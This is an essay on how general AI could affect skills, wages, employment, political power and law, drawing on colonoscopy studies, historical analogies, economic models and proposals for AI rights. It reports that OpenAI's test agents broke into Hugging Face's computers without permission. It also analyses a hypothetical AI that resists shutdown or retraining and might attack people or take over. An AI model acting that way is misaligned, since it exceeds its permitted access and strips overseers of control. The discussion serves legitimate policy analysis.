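Go players improved partly because they still had to compete without the machine. Doctors can leave their software switched on, and one study suggests that this may weaken their skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics where doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then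 on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on.

The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One possible reason is that doctors come to rely on the software's marks. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move around the picture less when the software is on.

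Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients differed too, and although the team adjusted for age and sex, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. The doctors may also have hurried because they had more patients. Zhou points out that nobody recorded how long they spent looking.

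That explanation also fits the results with the software. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill could account for this only if it outweighed the software's help. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower detection rates both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that if doctors get worse without AI once they are used to it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without it will exaggerate its benefit.

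Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

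| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the team found no lasting gain or loss in either group. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12, which is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate but not against a smaller one.

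Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. But Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that had the software in only half its examination rooms and found that detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. The doctors may have improved with practice in that time, which could have hidden some loss.

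AI may weaken this skill while doctors are using it, but the evidence is thin. Any loss would matter more if doctors are also supposed to catch the software's mistakes, which takes the same skill, than if the software always works.

### Horses and the machines that replaced them

American railways grew from about 30,000 miles of line in 1860 to 254,000 in 1916. Over nearly the same period, the number of horses and mules on farms rose from about 7 million to a peak of 26.5 million in 1915. Trains replaced stagecoaches and long-distance wagons, but people still needed horses to haul goods to and from stations. Railways also opened up new land, which farmers ploughed with horses.

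Motor vehicles and tractors could do the jobs that trains had left to horses. Farms had about 25,000 tractors in 1915, 920,000 in 1930 and 4.7 million in 1960. The number of horses and mules fell to 19 million by 1930 and about 3 million by 1960, an average decline of nearly 5% a year from the peak. Owners sold many for slaughter and bred fewer to replace them. The United States now has between 6 and 7 million horses, including those kept off farms. Most are for riding, racing and showing, so horses, much like chess players, have survived because people like them.

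In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that human workers could become less important to production, as horses had. The railway years make his comparison more worrying, because as late as 1910 horses had prospered alongside powerful machines for two generations. A machine that does part of a job can increase the demand for whoever does the rest. Current AI systems often still need a person to finish an office task, so steady employment today is weak evidence of what would happen if they could finish it alone.

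### Hand-loom weavers

Edmund Cartwright patented his first power loom in 1785, but it worked badly, and others spent decades improving it. Historians' estimates for the British cotton industry show how long people kept weaving by hand.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,000 |
| 1829 | About 240,000 | 55,500 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 100,000 |
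| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 |
| 1861 | Perhaps 7,000 | 400,000 |

Their pay collapsed long before their numbers did. In Bolton, a Lancashire town known for fine cotton, a weaver earned an average of about 33 shillings a week in 1795, 14 in 1815 and five and a half around 1830. Some 70% of that fall came by 1815, when power looms were still rare, so the looms can't have caused most of it. Spinning machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful, and plain weaving was easy to learn, so too many people took it up. War also disrupted trade. Power looms then kept pay from recovering. (Prices fell after 1815, so the later drop in what weavers could buy was smaller than the drop in shillings.)

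Low pay also helped handloom weaving survive, because employers had less reason to buy power looms while weavers with their own looms would work for so little. Many older weavers had no other trade and disliked the discipline of the factory. Their children increasingly went into other work. The country adjusted over two generations, but a man who learned to weave in 1800 could spend the rest of his working life getting poorer.

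### What carries over to general AI

Games are a poor guide to most paid work because in a game it matters that a person is playing. Chess moves aren't sold as a product, and a contest between two engines draws a far smaller audience than a world championship. Someone with an adenoma wants a doctor to find it and may not care whether a machine helped. Live music, sport and some kinds of care are probably more like chess, while bookkeeping is more like cloth, where buyers mainly want the product.

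The brief success of the centaurs is more likely to be repeated in other fields. A person can improve a machine's work while they can still tell when it is wrong, but that ability becomes less useful as the machine improves. The partnership in chess lasted perhaps 15 years. Partnerships elsewhere could be much shorter where AI advances faster, or longer where checking an answer is far easier than producing it. For example, a person who can't program may still notice that a program printed the wrong invoice.

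Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own shares in the machines and vote. The weavers could learn new trades too, but they had little political power. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected the minimum wage they had petitioned for, and most of them still could not vote after the reform of 1832. Most adults in rich countries can now vote, which is a real difference from both precedents.

The weavers' children could find other kinds of work, an option that general AI might remove. The power loom could only weave, so people were still needed in shops, offices and mines and on the railways. General AI could, by definition, do nearly all mental work, including most of the new desk jobs it might create. People would still have physical work as long as robots stay clumsy, as well as jobs where customers want a person. Nobody knows how many people those jobs could employ, or at what pay.

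A chess engine is also unusually easy to live with. It can win every game without affecting anything beyond the board, and anyone can close the program. By contrast, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without permission. The decades since Deep Blue show that people can enjoy life alongside a machine that outplays them, but chess players have never had to stop an engine from doing something other than playing chess.

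## What would a long coexistence do to work, power and law?

General AI could lower the pay for nearly all mental work, even where people keep their jobs. Suppose a machine does an hour of a bookkeeper's work for \$5 of computing. An employer who cares only about the books won't pay a person more than \$5 for the same output. If the machine's work needs \$3 worth of checking, the limit rises to \$8. A bookkeeper who works twice as fast as average could earn twice the limit, and one whose clients insist on dealing with a person could earn more.

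How far general AI would limit wages depends on what it costs to run as well as what it can do. A machine that keeps perfect books for \$500 an hour won't replace a bookkeeper who charges far less. Nobody knows what general AI will cost to run, but Carlsmith's estimates of how much computing the brain does give a very rough idea. His central figure is $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is about the most that Nvidia's H100 chip can do. The chip rented for roughly \$2 to \$3 an hour in 2025, so a program as efficient as a brain would cap pay for mental work at that rate. At the top of his plausible range, which is 100 times higher, the cap would be \$200 to \$300 an hour, more than almost anyone earns.

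### Automation against saving

Before machines can do everything, automation can also raise wages, because people become more valuable at the work machines can't do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this as a race. The model divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do the tasks that need less than a certain amount of computing, and only people can do the rest. The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one can't easily make up for doing too little of another.

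With the values they use in their simulations, output while labour is still scarce is

$$Y=\frac{A}{\Phi^2/K+(1-\Phi)^2/L}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital (machines, buildings and so on), $L$ the amount of labour and $A$ the general level of productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. At their starting point machines can do 61% of tasks, the wage is 1.40 and workers get 66% of all income.

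If capital stayed the same while machines learned to do 80% of tasks, the wage under this formula would be 0.62. At 82%, it would fall to its minimum of 0.50, even though people would still be needed for nearly a fifth of all tasks. This is because displaced workers would crowd into the remaining work until an extra worker was worth no more than an extra machine.

Saving pushes wages up by adding capital. If capital doubled by the time machines could do 80% of tasks, the wage would be 1.67, higher than at the start. Their results imply that wages grow faster as automation speeds up, until machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Beyond that, wage growth slows, and above 18% a year wages collapse because saving can't keep up. Once machines can do everything, the wage is 0.50, 64% below its starting level, no matter how much people save.

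Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They take the dates for the two AGI scenarios from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Work left for people | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Always some; machines take over 1% of the rest each year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
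| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Much less at first, but a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

After the collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, the economy grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, so the figure is best read as showing how much the assumptions matter. One assumption is that people can keep making more of every input to production. When Korinek and Suh add an input with a fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case.

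A society might reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. Slowing automation could also help workers, but society would give up a growing share of its possible output.

In the basic model nobody goes hungry when wages collapse, because a single typical household does all the work and owns all the capital. In the United States, by contrast, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of company shares, and the poorer half own about 1%.

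### When computing earns nearly everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks where the economy ends up in the long run. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can do any kind of valuable work, including physical and social work, and that the world's computing keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions, a very good artificial therapist might need a huge amount of computing to make up for not being human, but a finite amount would be enough.

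Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Food and energy are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, because growth can continue with only a fixed amount of it. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Pay for supplementary work is limited by the cost of the computing that could replace it, because machines would take over the work if it paid more.

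Wages don't fall to zero in this economy, because computing always has other valuable uses. An hour of human work saves a certain amount of it, and that saving is what the hour is worth. But the saving stays the same while the economy grows, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If $H$ is the computing needed to replace all workers and $Q$ is all the computing there is, then

$$\text{labour's share}\leq\frac{H}{Q+H}.$$

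Suppose that replacing each of 4 billion workers takes $10^{16}$ operations a second, the low end of one range Restrepo gives for the brain. $H$ is then $4\times10^{25}$. He puts existing capacity at $10^{21}$, based on an estimate for early 2023. If capacity doubled every year, it would equal $H$ after about 15 years, and labour's share could then be at most half. After 22 years, labour's share could be at most 1%. The formula applies only once machines do all the bottleneck work, and an efficient program might need far less computing than a brain. Still, on these figures, a shortage of chips could protect wages for a decade or more after the first general AI.

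Restrepo also shows that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as they did before. But his starting economy has no computing, whereas people today work with machines that make them more productive, so wages could still fall below today's level. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation are 0.50, which counts as a collapse even though workers would earn the same with no machines at all. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce resources such as land, though he expects AI to make many of these less scarce.

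Whether work changes gradually or suddenly would depend on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes cheap enough, and people have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful but the right method is hard to find, each discovery can wipe out a skill's value at once. Astra's run on the games of ARC-AGI-3 cost at least nine times what people would have cost, which looks more like the gradual case, but prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast.

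### Young workers in 2026

Both models describe an economy that doesn't exist yet. The best place to look for early signs of it is among people starting their careers, because firms can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample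 grew by about 6%.

The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their work. Firms have hired fewer young people but haven't cut base pay. This differs from the simplest version of the wage models, in which pay adjusts rather than employment.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked instead at unemployment in a national survey. They focused on June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, and found no spike compared with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates also didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but didn't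 change the conclusion. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων*, a news story about the study, gives the rate for the three months as 7.3%. The summer averages since 2022 ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring*.

Both results can be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a café is missing from the payroll figures for programmers but isn't unemployed. Many graduates are in a similar position. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure that 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, which usually means working in a job that doesn't need a degree. But many graduates were also underemployed before ChatGPT was released.

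It is also unclear how much of the gap in the payroll data comes from AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. Firms may not want to train beginners they rarely see. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence for this, since unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do from home. EPI's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

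Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after allowing for remote work, and it kept widening through mid-2026. But it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The evidence is compatible with AI closing some entry-level jobs, but it doesn't show general job losses. Even a narrow effect could matter later, because workers such as accountants gain their experience in entry-level jobs.

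### What a citizen's income would cost

If wages did collapse, people would need another income. A citizen's income is a regular payment to everybody, with no requirement to work. In the United States, \$1,000 a month for each of about 267 million adults would cost

$$267\ \text{million}\times\$12{,}000\approx\$3.2\ \text{trillion a year}.$$

That is about 11% of the country's output in 2024 and nearly two-thirds of federal revenue that year. It would replace only about a fifth of what employees earned. Many people would pay much of it back in higher taxes, so the net cost would be smaller. With a flat tax of about 21% on all employees' pay, for example, a single worker earning less than about \$56,000 would come out ahead.

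But a tax on pay would raise nothing if pay disappeared. The \$3.2 trillion would then have to come from the owners of capital, and it equals roughly four-fifths of all American corporate profits in 2024. Growth would eventually make the payment easy to afford. After ten years of the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, 11% of output would pay every adult nearly \$63,000 a year at today's prices. The hard period would come earlier, if many people lost their incomes when the boom had barely begun.

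Cash trials test another part of the proposal, how people behave when they get the money. In one of the largest American trials, organised by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received \$1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and a comparison group of 2,000 received \$50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those who got \$1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. The share with a job or looking for one was 2 percentage points lower, and yearly income, excluding the payments, was about \$1,500 lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and didn't find better jobs. A companion study found less stress and hunger in the first year, but these benefits had faded by the second.

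So the payments led few people to give up work, and they didn't transform people's lives. The trial can't show what would happen if everyone received the money for life, or if there were no jobs to return to. A drop in working hours counts as a loss in today's economy, but it would hardly matter in one where machines do most of the work.

### Status and free time

Money might not make up for the loss of work. Restrepo points out that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an economy run by AGI nobody would notice. Generations might grow up knowing that a machine could do any mental task better than they can. They might feel worthless, or they might enjoy having more time.

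Research on unemployment supports the worry. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their wages. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that people did less with their spare time, although they had much more of it. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging. Poverty explains some of this, but a later experiment separated the effects of work and pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly gave Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh either a part-time job, the same amount of money without a job, or neither. The job improved people's mental wellbeing much more than the money did, and 66% of the workers were willing to go on working for a while without pay.

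Other research suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking a social expectation. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their days and incomes hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job, and they became noticeably more satisfied with life. If this were the whole explanation, people would be fairly comfortable without work in a society where few had it. The refugee experiment counts against that, because people in the camps benefited from having something useful to do even though jobs were scarce and being without one was normal.

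People may not need much paid work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed more than 70,000 British adults and found that people who moved from no job to about eight hours of paid work a week had better mental health. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit. Healthier people may find it easier to get jobs, which could explain part of the difference, but the result makes a short working week look more promising than full-time work or none.

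Being outclassed is probably easier to bear than being useless. Chess and Go players still enjoy games that machines play better. Most people already know they aren't the best at what they do, and they tend to compare themselves with neighbours and colleagues. But a doctor whose patients prefer the machine loses the chance to help them, which was part of why her skill mattered to her. Looking after children or organising a club could still make people feel useful, as long as others want a person to do it.

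### If states and firms no longer need people

People who depend on a citizen's income also depend on whoever pays it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control of its own institutions even if no AI system seizes power. The argument has roughly five steps.

1. Firms, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, purchases and consent.
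2. AI becomes able to replace people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition pushes firms and states to let it, because those that refuse fall behind.
4. Ignoring what people want then costs very little, so their wishes have less and less effect.
5. People can't easily use one institution to correct another, because all of them are changing in the same way.

The first step fits much of history. About 35% of American federal revenue comes from payroll taxes and another 49% from income tax, most of it on wages. A government that lets its workers get sick or leave loses money. Rulers also need people who will carry out orders. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The security forces did not shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. A government whose police were machines it controlled wouldn't have to worry about whether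 they would obey.

In the third step, good intentions might not be enough. A bank may want to keep its human loan officers, but if its rivals use AI to decide faster and at lower cost, it will lose customers. If every bank makes the sensible choice and switches to AI, no person in the industry will decide who gets a loan. The last step is the most speculative. A parliament could, for example, tax the firms that own the computing, but by then those firms might pay for election campaigns and run the services that give voters their news.

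Pensioners show that some people can keep political power without working, but not that a whole population can. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, even though they no longer need their work. The United States paid out about \$1.5 trillion in Social Security benefits in 2024, mostly to retired people. Politicians rarely dare to propose cuts, because pensioners vote and have children who expect to retire one day. But pensioners live in a society that still runs on human work, and human officials count their votes and send their payments.

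Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from a resource that needs few workers. Many are dictatorships, but Norway, which had a strong democracy before it found oil in 1969, is not. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did harm democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income away from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from computing, and whether democratic institutions are strong before that income arrives.

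Another reply is that people will have AI too. If everyone had a capable assistant that faithfully pursued its user's interests, citizens could read every budget and notice early when an institution stopped serving them. This would help most against steps 4 and 5. But the assistants would have to be faithful, which developers can't yet verify by looking inside them. Faithful assistants also wouldn't remove the competition in step 3, which might prevent the bank's managers from stopping even if they saw exactly what was happening.

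The argument is more convincing about firms than about states. Firms already let workers go when they no longer need them, while democratic states have mostly kept supporting citizens who can't work. Institutions change slowly, so a coexistence of ten or twenty years might leave most of them intact. If it lasted several generations, though, voters would have to rely on officials who had never needed them.

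### Contracts with machines

Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about people losing power without a fight, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein worry about conflict between people and AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose giving some AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

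They imagine a general AI with goals that differ from ours. Its owners may want to switch it off or retrain it, which it has a reason to prevent. Neither side can trust the other's promises. Some invented payoffs illustrate the problem, with the people's payoff first in each pair.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

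People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they could have had if neither attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. People can't solve it by promising not to harm the AI, because they could break the promise whenever that suited them.

Trade might solve it. If an AI can earn money and spend it on things it wants, such as computing time, both sides gain a little from each deal and have a reason to protect the next one. Suppose that after any attack both sides fight from then on and get 1 each round, and that the chance of another round is always $\delta$. Keeping the peace is then worthwhile when

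$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\geq5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds if $\delta$ is at least one half. An AI with property also has something to lose, so courts could fine it.

This assumes that the victim of an attack survives to retaliate. A much more capable AI might win permanently. If it expects to gain $t$ a round from trade, $V$ a round from complete victory and nothing from defeat, and its chance of winning is $p$, peace is the better choice only when $t>pV$. With $t=3$ and $V=5$, peace is better for the AI while its chance of winning is below 60%. Trade therefore protects people less as AI pulls further ahead of them.

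Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But in Restrepo's model, the value of people's work is capped by the cost of replacing it with computing. People can still sell their work, but an AI would gain less and less from trading with them relative to everything else it could do. The land and energy people use might be worth more to the AI than their work, just as horses' pasture eventually became worth more to farmers than the horses' work.

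Property rights for AI systems could also speed up the loss of human power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An AI doesn't have to eat or retire, so it could save nearly all its income. If AI systems owned 1% of the world's wealth and their wealth grew 5% a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half after about 94 years. The effect would be small over two decades of coexistence but large over two centuries. A law could limit what AI systems may own, or tax large holdings, but either measure would reduce what they have to gain from peace.

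It is unclear who the AI party to a contract would be. A company can run a thousand copies of the same program, and a court would have to decide whether they all owe a debt that one took on. A bargain also needs a party with fairly stable wants. It is hard to think of a wage that would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is much better suited to a future system that makes long-term plans than to those agents.

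### What the law covers now

No country treats an AI system as a person who can own things. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but more than 150 experts objected and the Commission never proposed it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an AI can't be named as the inventor in a patent application.

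Machines already make contracts on behalf of people and companies. Under a model law that nearly all American states have adopted, two programs can agree a deal that binds their users, even if no person looks at it. A Canadian tribunal applied a similar principle in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

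A company may offer a way around a program's lack of legal personhood. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company laws would let a person set up a company, put a program in charge of it and then leave, so that the company has no human members. The company could still own property and sue. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this, and the question matters more as programs become able to run a business.

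Newer rules cover how machines interact with people. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to tell users they were talking to a machine, remind them to take a break after two hours and step in if they became emotionally dependent. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their customisable human-like agents. California's narrower law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires reminders at least every three hours for users known to be children.
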